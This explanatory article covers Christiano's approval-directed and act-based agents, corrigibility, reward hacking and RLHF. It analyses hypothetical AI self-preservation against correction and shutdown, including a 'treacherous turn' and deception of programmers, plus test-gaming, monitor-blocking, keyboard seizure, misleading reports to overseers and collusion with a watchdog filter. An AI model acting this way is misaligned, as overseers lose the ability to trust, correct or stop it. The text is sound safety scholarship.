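# Approval-directed and act-based agents, and what became of them in assistants trained from human feedback

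## Goals, rewards and training from human feedback

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that picks each action by predicting how highly a particular person, its overseer, would rate that action after considering it at length. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed building such agents between 2014 and 2016. He also described a wider class of act-based agents, which serve what their user wants done next. Most writers on AI safety then assumed that AI systems would pursue long-term goals, and both proposals were alternatives to that kind of system. The proposals faded as separate designs. Meanwhile, companies came to train AI assistants such as ChatGPT with a method that clearly resembles them, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and training makes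 the kind they prefer more likely.

### Goal-directed agents and the worry of 2014

A goal-directed agent chooses actions for the outcomes it expects them to bring about. In the standard theory, it has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility. This definition doesn't guarantee that the numbers match what the designers want, and specifying numbers that do is harder for more open-ended tasks.

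*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why an agent given the wrong goal may resist correction. (A first version was out by October 2014; see the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, 2014.) Suppose the programmers meant the agent to maximize one function, U\*, but gave it another, U, by mistake. If they correct the mistake, the future will contain an agent working for U\*, and so in most cases less of what U measures. The agent therefore has an incentive to prevent the correction, even if it understands perfectly well that its programmers intended U\*, because understanding the mistake gives it no reason to care about it. While the programmers can still switch it off, its best policy may be to act as though U\* were its goal until they no longer can.

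*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the best-known illustration. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do that is to be useful and pleasant, and it gets better at both. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If it cannot yet overcome resistance, it may hide the idea until it can. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". It is a problem for testing because every test before the turn comes out well.

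An off switch does not obviously help, as an example based on the model that Soares and colleagues used shows. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for its task if nobody presses the button and 0 for shutting down if somebody does, and the programmers will press it with probability one half. The agent's expected score is 5. If deceiving the programmers lowers its task score to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it deceives them. Giving it 20 points for shutting down reverses the problem. It then expects 15 points if it does not interfere, but if it gives up a task point to alarm the programmers into a 90% chance of pressing, it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Giving it 10 points for either outcome removes both incentives in this toy case. But Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements, one of which was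 that any new system the agent builds must also obey the button. They also did not trust a penalty for deception, because an agent with something to gain would look for ways of misleading people that the penalty did not cover.

These are arguments from definitions, and in 2014 nobody had a system to test them on. They apply to an agent that weighs long-run outcomes and is capable enough to consider interfering with its overseers; Soares and colleagues granted that a simple program can easily be made to shut down. Christiano accepted the worry. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital, he wrote that a wrong goal produces a system that opposes its users and has a motive to conceal the problem. Others looked for a better goal, but he proposed that the agent choose actions by its overseer's approval of the actions themselves.

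### Rewards and how far ahead they count

Developers of present-day systems rarely write down a utility function. They train, and much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a score. At each step the agent finds itself in some state and takes an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward*, a single number, follows the action. The *return* is the total of the rewards over a whole run of steps, and a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the ones that come later: a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its face value. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Set γ to 0 and everything after the next reward drops out:

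$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\right]\quad\text{becomes}\quad\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_t\right]\quad\text{when }\gamma=0$$

The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count. *Myopic optimization* is training that reinforces each action only by its own reward, as on the right.

Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. If the room is at 62°F and the heater adds three degrees per step, switching it on earns nothing at first, when the room reaches 65°F, and 1 a step later, at 68°F. With a discount factor of 0.9, that later reward is worth 0.9 today, so heating is better than leaving the room cold. With a discount factor of 0, both choices are worth 0, so heating has no advantage. This can be fixed by lengthening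 the horizon, or by keeping it short and having someone who can foresee the warm room reward the act of switching on the heater. Christiano's approval-directed agent takes the second approach, relying on its overseer's judgement for foresight.

A system trained with a short horizon may still plan ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on myopic optimization, that language models learn by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Myopic optimization removes the pressure towards plans whose benefits come only later, but a model might follow such a plan anyway because of something it learned elsewhere in training.

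### Reward hacking

Rewards, like goals, may not match what the designers care about. *Reward hacking* is getting high reward by behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues classify reward hacking by how many actions it takes.

Reward hacking is *single-step* if it takes only one action. For example, a chatbot may get a good rating for a reply that endorses a user's mistaken belief, without planning any further steps. This is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or usefulness.

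A reward hack is *multi-step* if it requires at least two actions, neither of which is enough alone. In one environment built by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to be graded by those tests. The hack is to write correct but trivially easy tests, and then a program that passes them but would fail thorough ones. The model is rewarded for valid and correct tests as soon as it writes them, whether they are easy or hard, but making them easy helps it only when it submits the program. In another environment, a simple grid world, the agent blocks the camera that monitors its work and then scores twice for a job it should do once.

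Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. That works only for behaviour they can recognise as bad, and multi-step hacks are harder to recognise because there are more possible sequences than single actions, and because an early step can spoil the evidence people use to judge a later one. Farquhar and colleagues describe a 2016 match in which the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Go has a perfect reward, since winning is exactly what the designers wanted. When the reward is flawed, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and the overseer often cannot tell which.

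### RLHF in three stages

The standard method comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT by some months. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described it, and Christiano was a co-author. The team began with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgement.

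**Demonstrations.** The contractors wrote good replies to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these replies, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers requests that the original might only have continued.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine replies from best to worst. Each ranking breaks into pairs, so nine replies yield 36 comparisons. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, on these comparisons. It takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, a prediction of how people would judge that reply.

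During reinforcement learning, the model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model, rather than people, scored each answer, and the learning algorithm shifted the model towards answers with higher scores.

The second stage has to turn "A is better than B" into numbers. It does so by treating the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a person prefers the first reply:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

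Suppose three in four labelers prefer A to B. The odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so the reward model should score A 1.10 higher than B. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1.10 and 0 are equivalent to scores of 7.10 and 6. The loss on each labeler's judgement is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that judgement, and fitting finds the gap that minimizes the average loss. With three votes for A and one for B, the average loss is 0.69 for a gap of 0, 0.80 for a gap of 3, and 0.56, the minimum, for a gap of 1.10.

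The third stage then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where x is the prompt, y the reply, r the reward model, π the model in training and π₀ the model as it stood after the demonstrations. The second term is a penalty for drift. It grows as the model gives its replies much more probability than the starting model did, and β sets how much that costs. (Ouyang and colleagues added a further term, which I leave aside here, to preserve performance on other language tasks.)

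In the exact solution to the trade-off between the two terms, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e raised to the power (r_A − r_B)/β. With the gap of 1.10, the odds are multiplied by 3 when β is 1, by 9 when β is 0.5, and by about 60,000 when β is 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a three-to-one majority into near certainty, and it amplifies any error in the reward model in the same way.

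The training signal was imperfect. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with one another. The labelers also put helpfulness to the user first when they made the training comparisons, but Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Labelers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

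Classic RLHF is myopic from one reply to the next, because each episode consists of one prompt, one reply and one reward. A step ends only when a reward arrives or the environment responds, so a reply of several hundred tokens is a single action, with no later reward to influence it. Lambert notes that implementations usually set the discount factor to 1. This doesn't make the training less myopic, because it only spreads the one reward evenly over the reply's tokens.

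Assistants in 2026 go through more training than this. Lambert describes a sequence in which developers combine imitation of good answers, training on preferences (now supplied by AI models as well as people), and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The last uses outcome rewards, which depend on the measured result of a task rather than anyone's opinion of the steps. For example, in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan trips through a series of searches. Their sparsest scheme gave a reward only when the final itinerary passed every check.

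An assistant trained on human ratings thus has much in common with the agent Christiano described, because its training scores each reply with a model of human judgement and favours the highest-scoring ones. But Christiano's case for safety depended on an overseer who considers each action at length, and on an agent with no further goal to protect. It therefore remains open whether RLHF carried out the earlier proposals or kept their form without their safety argument.

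## What the proposals of 2014 to 2016 told an agent to do

Christiano introduced approval-directed agents in an essay of 1 December 2014, now on Arbital, through two characters, a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(a)\right]$$

Here R(a) is the rating Hugh would give action a "if he considered it at length". The expectation averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Arthur assigns to each. A goal-directed agent would use the utility of the action's outcome in place of R(a).

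The two rules often pick the same action, because Hugh cares about outcomes too. Christiano advised Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects the first to have better consequences. The rules differ over consequences that Hugh can't foresee. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the move that gives it the best chance of winning, while Arthur plays the move that Hugh would like best after studying the board. If Hugh would mistake a winning sacrifice for a blunder however long he studied the board, Arthur doesn't play it.

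Christiano restated the rule a year later in *Abstract approval-direction*, which Taylor et al. (2016) date to 28 November 2015. In this version the agent maximizes V(a), the extent to which its operator would consider a to be a good action "upon reflection". A programmer would have to define both "the operator" and "upon reflection", and much of Christiano's writing on the subject consists of different ways to do that.

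### Ratings that Hugh seldom gives

In Christiano's proposal, Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give, so Hugh doesn't normally rate anything. This lets one Hugh oversee any number of Arthurs and keeps his time free. The predicted rating can also reflect more thought than anyone could give it in practice, since nobody has to do the thinking.

A reader of *Recent AI safety work*, a forum post in which Christiano summarized these ideas, took this to mean that Arthur contains a near-perfect simulation of Hugh. Christiano replied that Arthur no more simulates Hugh than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe. Arthur predicts approval, a goal-directed agent predicts consequences, and either can predict well or badly. Programmers could therefore build a crude approval-directed agent right away and improve it as their methods of prediction improved. Arthur would need unlimited computing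 power to resemble an emulation of Hugh with endless time to think.

It also matters whether the rating comes from Hugh as he is now or as he will be after the agent acts. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, a post from 2026 ("IDA" is another name for iterated amplification, Christiano's later training scheme), explains this with a distinction that Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, drew in 2018. Suppose an agent thinks of a plan to brainwash Hugh. If the agent maximizes the rating it will eventually receive, it will favor the plan, because a brainwashed Hugh will approve of everything. An approval-directed agent goes by what Hugh thinks of the plan now, before any brainwashing, and he presumably thinks it's terrible.

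### The weaker of the two sets the limit

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of its decisions can't exceed the ability of the weaker one. In chess, for example, Arthur's skill is wasted if Hugh is a poor judge of the game, and Arthur will miss moves that Hugh would have recognised as brilliant if it is a poor predictor.

This raises the question of why Hugh would want Arthur at all. Part of Christiano's answer was simply that automation saves Hugh's time. The rest was a set of ways to make the hypothetical Hugh a much better judge than the real one:

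- He can think about each decision for far longer than would be practical if he had to make it himself.
- He can judge Arthur's decisions at a very low level of detail. In chess he might rate each choice about which line of play to explore next, where otherwise he would rate only the final move.
- He can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.
- He can have help from AI. Arthur might advise him on how to define a better overseer, advise him while he rates, or itself oversee a more capable successor.

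The second of these could make the system much smarter than Hugh if Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and each one reflects hours of Hugh's thought. Christiano accepted that such an agent might make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he considered this an advantage. But Hugh's approval of every part does not guarantee that he could have judged the whole.

The fourth way lets the limit move as Arthur improves. Arthur maximizes the approval of Hugh together with whatever help Hugh has, including Arthur, so improving Arthur also improves the judge. Christiano called this bootstrapping, and he hoped to begin with simple agents and ordinary people and improve both together.

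In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argued that the overseer needs to know only what the AI system knows. In his example, a diamond is in one of two boxes, and Arthur, the agent, has evidence that makes it 70% likely to be in box A. If Hugh, the overseer, has the same evidence, he will prefer A, and Arthur, predicting this, picks A. If Hugh instead knows for certain where the diamond is, Arthur still expects with 70% probability that he will favour A, because it doesn't know what Hugh knows. It picks A again, so Hugh's extra knowledge makes no difference. By contrast, an overseer who had to rate whole futures might need to understand billions of years of history in worlds that would seem alien to him.

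But the argument requires Hugh to know everything that Arthur knows, which is hard to arrange when Arthur has read more than any person could. Christiano called it a key question for the field whether AI assistants could bring people up to that level.

### Three ways to define approval

Before a program can consult "the rating Hugh would give," someone has to define it in terms the program can use. Christiano imagined a black box that does the hard part of a sophisticated AI's work and asked what a programmer would need to add. He started with the most convenient kind of box.

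An approval-directed agent is easiest to build from a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary English. The programmer has the system consider a question like "If the overseer, Hugh, understood the situation and had a few hours to decide, how good would he say action a is on a scale from 0 to 1?" The program works out the expected answer for each action and takes the action with the highest. Replacing Hugh with a more capable overseer only requires rewording the question.

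Christiano deliberately limited Hugh's reflection to a "few hours". A person who reflected for centuries, or came to believe he was inside a thought experiment, might end up with strange priorities, such as caring less about the real world. Christiano thought the results of an afternoon's reflection would stay close to the views people actually hold and be easier to predict. He suggested specifying that Hugh spends the hours at his desk under completely normal conditions.

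The other extreme is a "math intuition module", which can assign probabilities only to perfectly precise statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". The programmer therefore has to write down Hugh's considered approval as an algorithm. Christiano had published attempts at this and was hesitant about them, but he found it promising that any progress was possible here. He expected real systems to fall between the two extremes and to share some but not all of our concepts.

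The third kind of box was the one he felt least comfortable with. It only learns from examples: show it some inputs with their correct outputs, and it predicts the output for a new input. Approval then has no definition apart from the ratings that Hugh has entered. The agent runs in a loop:

1. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two things, its observations at each time and Hugh's approval, at each time, of every action open to it.
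2. At time T it takes the action with the highest expected approval at T.
3. The clock advances by one, and Arthur records what it observes next.
4. Hugh may enter a rating, if he wishes, for any action at any time. It can be an action from long ago, or one that Arthur considered and didn't take.
5. Arthur updates its model with whatever Hugh has entered, and the loop begins again.

Suppose that on Monday Arthur answers a customer's complaint without asking Hugh. On Wednesday Hugh reads the reply and rates Monday's action 0.2 and the alternative of checking with him first 0.9. When a similar complaint arrives on Thursday, Arthur predicts a higher rating for checking, so it checks, without Hugh having had to write a rule about complaints.

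Christiano compared this loop with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner that chooses actions to maximize the total reward it expects. A clever enough Arthur will work out, as AIXI would, that "approval" in practice means whatever Hugh later types in. AIXI would then have a reason to influence what Hugh types. Christiano argued that Arthur does not try to, because it only picks the action with the highest predicted entry for the current step.

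That argument has unresolved problems, some of which Christiano pointed out himself. What Hugh types next week depends partly on what Arthur does before then, so Arthur has to predict its own behaviour to predict Hugh's. Someone else might also get access to the keyboard, and if Arthur expects an impostor to enter ratings, that expectation can affect its choices before any are entered. Christiano wrote that he wouldn't use the loop where much was at stake. One improvement he considered was giving Arthur facts about approval as well as example ratings, which would bring the design somewhat closer to an explicit definition.

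By the time of *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano preferred learning from examples. This method supplies both missing definitions, since the operator is the person who produces the ratings and reflection is whatever that person did before producing them. But the ratings must come from a process that really takes place, which rules out much of what a hypothetical Hugh could do. Christiano now had in mind about a week of work by people using existing AI systems, and he left open whether that would leave them well enough informed.

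### Ratings on a dangerous bridge

If Arthur knew exactly how Hugh would rate each action, Hugh could give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, and Arthur would do what Hugh wanted. Usually Arthur will be unsure, so the size of each rating matters as well as the order. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold.

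Suppose Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to the rest. Driving is best if the bridge holds, which Arthur thinks is 99% likely, so Arthur expects driving to score 0.99. A detour is best only if the bridge would collapse, so its expected score is 0.01. Arthur therefore drives. It would do so even if a collapse killed everyone in the car, because the ratings don't reflect how bad the wrong choice is. Hugh's extra knowledge was harmless in the two-box case because both wrong guesses were equally bad.

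Christiano offered two remedies. Hugh can rate what was best *ex ante*, that is, given what Arthur knew when it chose. Driving then gets a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Alternatively, Hugh can make the ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome is, with a very low rating for a collapse and only a small deduction for unnecessary caution. To put numbers on this, suppose that a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets 0 and a detour always gets 0.995. (The 0.995 is an illustration and doesn't come from Christiano.)

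| How Hugh rates | Driving, if the bridge holds | Driving, if it collapses | Detour | Expected rating of driving | Expected rating of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best | 1 | 0 | 0 if the bridge holds, 1 if not | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 for the best action given what Arthur knew | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| By how good the outcome is | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

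With the third set of ratings, the detour narrowly wins. If Hugh had given it 0.98, which also sounds very good, Arthur would have crossed instead. In general, the detour wins if the deduction for caution is less than 1% of the gap between a safe crossing and a collapse. Hugh can't rate a collapse below 0, however much it horrifies him, so he has to fit every tolerable action into a narrow range near 1, which takes more precision than most people manage when they rate things.

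Christiano thought that Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that each is easier if he can see what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. Hugh might do this by taking enough time to study Arthur's thoughts, or by passing notes between the many hypothetical copies of himself as the thoughts develop. He might also approve only of thinking he can follow. When the stakes are high, he should sometimes give the best rating to consulting the real Hugh, even when Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur is in the habit of asking when it is wrong about what he wants.

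### Approving the agent's own reasoning

Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings in a goal-directed way, for example by performing a calculation because it expects the result to improve its prediction. Arthur would then be pursuing goals internally, even though its outward actions follow Hugh's approval.

Christiano's answer was *internal approval-direction*, in which the agent chooses each step of its own reasoning by whether the overseer would approve of it. Arthur performs the calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to perform it highly. Christiano argued that if Hugh's judgements are coherent, steps that Hugh approves of should add up to behaviour that Hugh approves of, just as steps that each serve a goal add up to behaviour that serves it.

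He gave the idea a more exact form in *Abstract approval-direction*, where he described two standards for an internal decision. In the first, the agent makes the decision in whatever way is expected to raise V(a), the approval of the action it finally takes. In the second, each internal decision i has an approval function of its own, Vᵢ, and the agent picks the option that scores highest on it:

$$\text{first: choose } a_i \text{ to maximize } \mathbb{E}\left[V(a)\right]\qquad\text{second: choose } a_i \text{ to maximize } V_i(a_i)$$

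Suppose a chess program is deciding whether to analyse an exchange of queens. By the first standard, it analyses the exchange if doing so is likely to lead to a move that Hugh rates higher. By the second, it does so if Hugh would approve of looking at the exchange. The two standards will usually agree here, but they give different answers when something Hugh would object to also raises the final rating. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a later post, Christiano gave the example of a system that looks for unknown security flaws in its overseer's computer, which it could use to register maximum approval. An overseer with insight into the system's reasoning would disapprove of the search itself. Christiano preferred the second standard wherever programmers could implement it, although he didn't find the first especially worrying.

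Neither standard can govern every step of an agent's computation. A program moves data from register A to register B because that is the next instruction. It can't first check whether Hugh would approve, because the check itself involves moving data between registers, and each of those moves would need approval too. So at some level the agent has to act without consulting its model of Hugh.

Christiano replied that goal-directed agents face the same regress. They run code and follow rules of thumb that somebody chose, or that training selected, because these tended to serve the goal, and they don't check each instruction against it. An internally approval-directed agent would run code and rules of thumb selected because they tend to produce steps that Hugh approves of. In many cases, perhaps most, both agents would use the same rules of thumb, since a good way to decide what a piece of a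 program should do next is to ask what result you want in the end. The agents would then differ in what their designers try to preserve as they build and revise them.

He gave a small example from his own programming. He had recently written a function to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization program, using a simple rule that worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label. The program could use that model to choose a method, and ask him for more labels when the model was unsure. That part of the program would then do what he would have told it to do.

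It is less clear that the idea extends to a large neural network. There is plenty of data showing that X leads to Y, but little showing that a user approves of X, and there may be none for steps in a network's internal processing. Backpropagation, the standard way to train such networks, is also a difficulty because it adjusts each internal weight according to its effect on the final output. Christiano thought this could be read as a rough substitute for the separate functions Vᵢ, but if the substitute is too rough, the training falls back on the first standard without anyone having chosen it. He also had no theory of how a system built from approval-directed parts would behave as a whole. He had already written in the 2014 essay that whether an intelligent agent could be built without internal goal-directed behaviour was "probably the most important follow-up question".

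### The act-based class

Approval was one of several signals Christiano considered. In *Act based agents* he grouped three kinds of system under a name that he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (The post was probably out by early February 2016. Christiano, in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, includes it in an index of about forty posts that he seems to have last updated then.) The three differ in what they predict about the user:

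- An *approval-directed agent* takes the action that the user would most approve of.
- An *imitation learner* takes the action that the user would tell it to take.
- A *narrow value learner* takes the action that the user would prefer it to take.

These sound almost alike, but they differ in how an assistant would answer, for example, an invitation to a meeting at a bad time. The approval-directed agent sends the reply that its user would rate highest after looking at the options. The imitation learner sends the reply that the user would have dictated. The narrow value learner infers from what it knows about the user that she wants to keep Thursday afternoon free without offending this client, and looks for a reply that does both.

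All three serve their users' short-term instrumental preferences, meaning wishes about what to do next as a means to something else. Christiano thought this shared feature deserved more attention. None of the three needs a view about how the user's life, or the world, should turn out.

Christiano admitted that he couldn't say exactly where "short-term" or "narrow" ends. A person with a chess program may have several preferences, each broader than the last: to castle on this move, to avoid losing a bishop, to win the game, to have people respect her research team for winning, and to live a fulfilling life. She may also have narrower preferences about single steps in the program's search for a move, which is where internal approval-direction applies. Narrow and broad preferences differ in several ways, including how easily a machine can learn them and how much harm a mistake in learning them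 does. Christiano didn't know which difference mattered most.

The limit on Arthur applies to the whole class, because none of these systems has more foresight than its user. Christiano thought people only had to be close enough to their machines in ability that someone could take a few days to understand a decision the machine made in seconds. They could get help from other act-based agents, or hand the task to people they trust, such as engineers at Google. He thought the arrangement only had to work until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he wrote, and he saw little point in planning beyond that.

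A system that imitates people also has no obvious way to outperform them, or to do a task that machines can only do in a very inhuman way. Christiano noted in *Concrete approval-directed agents* that researchers used imitation where it happened to work well and had hardly explored it elsewhere.

### A version that someone could program

Christiano wrote *Concrete approval-directed agents* to describe an agent that corresponded, he said, to code one could "literally write today". It replaces the hypothetical Hugh with a human operator who really does review some actions and scores them from −1 to 1. A reinforcement learning algorithm, A, proposes the actions. A second one, B, looks for faults in them. Each time the system has to act, it goes through these steps:

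1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability the system takes it, and nothing more happens.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases B sees the proposal and either lets it pass or challenges it. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges the proposal, the system notifies the operator.
4. The operator investigates, with as many further approval-directed agents as she likes to help her find and weigh possible faults. These helpers follow the same steps, except that B sees every one of their proposals.
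5. She gives A a score of 1 if the proposal was good and −1 if it was bad. B gets 1 if it was right to challenge and −1 if it wasn't.
6. The system discards the proposal and asks A for a new one.

If B thinks the operator will uphold a challenge with probability p, it scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by challenging and 0 by staying silent, so it should challenge when p is above one half. This rule keeps the operator's workload small. Out of 100,000 actions, about 1,000 reach B, and if B challenges one in twenty of those, the operator has about 50 to judge.

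The 99% of A's actions that nobody looks at don't enter the labelled training data, so A is neither rewarded nor punished for them, even if they are bad. Training favours the proposals that score best if the operator reviews them, and A has to propose an action before the system decides whether to ask B. Training is also myopic, so A gains nothing from a proposal that only sets up a better score later. The operator can also score what A does with its memory, such as writing down something it expects to need or deleting part of its record, as she would any other action.

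Christiano set a high standard for success. An approval-directed agent should be able to do any task that people can otherwise automate, at not much more cost and in a way consistent with the operator's preferences. For example, if a system designed to make paperclips could design a rocket whenever that would help it make more paperclips, an approval-directed agent built with the same technology should be able to design the rocket for us, without side effects that we would be unhappy about.

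For this to work, three hopes have to hold, and he gave each a name.

**Explicability** is the hope that AI systems can explain why they want to do something nearly as well as they can choose what to do. The precise requirement is that a system can learn to behave well when its only feedback is on the quality of its explanations.

The second hope, **efficacy**, is that an operator helped by approval-directed agents can evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. Christiano meant that the operator and her assistants must learn to judge explanations without outside feedback to correct them, so that all the direction comes from her own choices. This is a stronger claim than the trivial one that a team that includes a clever machine is at least as clever as the machine.

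**Soundness** is the hope that A can't learn to win approval by other means, such as a useless action that withstands all criticism, or one designed so that merely looking at it distorts the operator's judgement. The operator can find some of these attacks by running the procedure and fixing whatever goes wrong, but that doesn't help when a single successful attack would do too much damage.

Explicability and efficacy are easy to satisfy when the operator can let the system try a task and see how it did. They become hard when she can't tell whether the system succeeded, when the task takes years, or when a trial would give the system a chance to interfere with her judgement. In practice, it is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to build a system that can explain to a person why a particular twitch of a motor was the right response to a gust of wind. Christiano expected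 that an agent built to his protocol would perform worse than the best existing systems in most domains, and that getting it to work well might change the design beyond recognition.

Christiano had already had to remove one safeguard from an earlier version, a "watchdog" filter that checked the output of A and B before the operator saw it. The filter was slightly less intelligent than A and B, on the theory that a weaker program could be trusted more. He then realised that A and B might implicitly communicate with the filter, in which case its limitations guaranteed nothing. He wrote that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

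## Why approval was thought safer than goals, and who disagreed

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to make mistakes. He argued that their mistakes would do less harm than those of goal-directed agents and would be easier to put right. He made most of this case in the 2014 essay on Arbital, a website where he and Yudkowsky also argued at length in the comments, and the rest in *Act based agents*, which is on Arbital as well. It comes apart into five claims:

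- The agent has no reason to influence how its overseer will judge it later.
- If the designers get the specification slightly wrong, the agent turns out lackadaisical, not hostile.
- The design settles very little in advance, so people can correct errors when they find them.
- The agent's plans stay within what the overseer can follow.
- A rough knowledge of people is enough to keep the agent from doing anything terrible.

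One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, an agent might not interfere with its overseer's future judgement but still do something disastrous that looks good to him today. Much of the criticism between 2014 and 2019 was about this possibility.

### Ratings now and ratings later

An invented example illustrates the first claim. Arthur manages a building project for Hugh. It has to send a progress report this week and a request for money next week. An honest report would mention that the building failed an inspection. Hugh would rate that report 0.6, and next week's request 0.6 too. A misleading report would leave the inspection out. Hugh would rate it only 0.4 if he thought it over with the facts in front of him. But the real Hugh skims it, believes all is well, and rates next week's request 1.0.

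If a misleading report earns Arthur a rating of 0.4 this week and 1.0 next week, and an honest one earns 0.6 each week, an agent that maximizes its total rating misleads Hugh, because 1.4 is more than 1.2. An approval-directed agent compares only this week's ratings, 0.4 and 0.6, and writes the honest report. Next week's rating doesn't affect this week's choice, so Arthur gains nothing by trying to influence Hugh's opinion in the meantime.

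Giving later ratings less weight, without ignoring them, is a weaker safeguard. With a discount factor γ, misleading Hugh pays whenever

$$0.4+\gamma>0.6+0.6\gamma,\quad\text{that is, whenever }\gamma>0.5$$

The threshold of 0.5 depends on these numbers. If Hugh would rate the misleading report 0.59, sending it would be worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.025.

Christiano used a different example, in which one action changes all of Hugh's ratings at once. Suppose Hugh would normally rate X 0.5 and Y 0.6, but doing X would make him add 0.2 to every rating he gives. An agent that wants the highest score does X, because it then gets 0.7, while Y would get only 0.6. Arthur does Y. If it expects to do X, it predicts ratings of 0.7 for X and 0.8 for Y. If it expects to do Y, it predicts 0.5 and 0.6. Y has the higher rating in both cases, so Arthur has no incentive to inflate the ratings.

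An odd exception arises when Arthur learns about approval from ratings that somebody actually types in, because its predictions can then confirm themselves. If Arthur predicts that it will seize the keyboard and enter a perfect rating for having seized it, seizing the keyboard has the highest predicted rating, so Arthur does it and the prediction comes true. If Arthur predicts that it will leave the keyboard alone, it expects Hugh to rate a seizure very low, so it does leave it alone. Christiano granted this, but he saw it as an incentive that Arthur could create for itself, not one that was there from the start.

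In the building project, the misleading report could be so well written that Hugh would give it 0.9 even after considering it at length. Arthur would then send it, because 0.9 is higher than 0.6. Ignoring next week does not help, because the deception wins approval this week. The first claim therefore holds for manipulation that lowers approval now to raise it later, which is the case researchers later analysed formally, but not for a single act that wins undeserved approval.

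### What a careless overseer gets

Christiano illustrated graceful failure mainly with a case in which Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and evaluates proposed actions only superficially. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, would then do its work half-heartedly, whereas a goal-directed agent might pursue a flawed version of Hugh's values and hide the flaw. Hugh would soon notice the problem unless he had deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. Christiano expected much the same if Arthur reasoned badly about Hugh, or if the designers described the rating process wrongly. If Arthur turned out to be cleverer than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence would be wasted, but people could fix that by trial and error.

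Christiano allowed for one kind of failure in which Arthur would deceive Hugh. If the designers' definition of "Hugh" accidentally picked out another intelligent being with its own aims, that being would want Arthur to look well behaved, because the real Hugh would correct the definition if he noticed anything wrong, and the impostor would lose its influence. Christiano thought this unlikely, since a botched definition of a person will rarely describe a different person of similar ability. He was less sure about agents that learn approval from examples.

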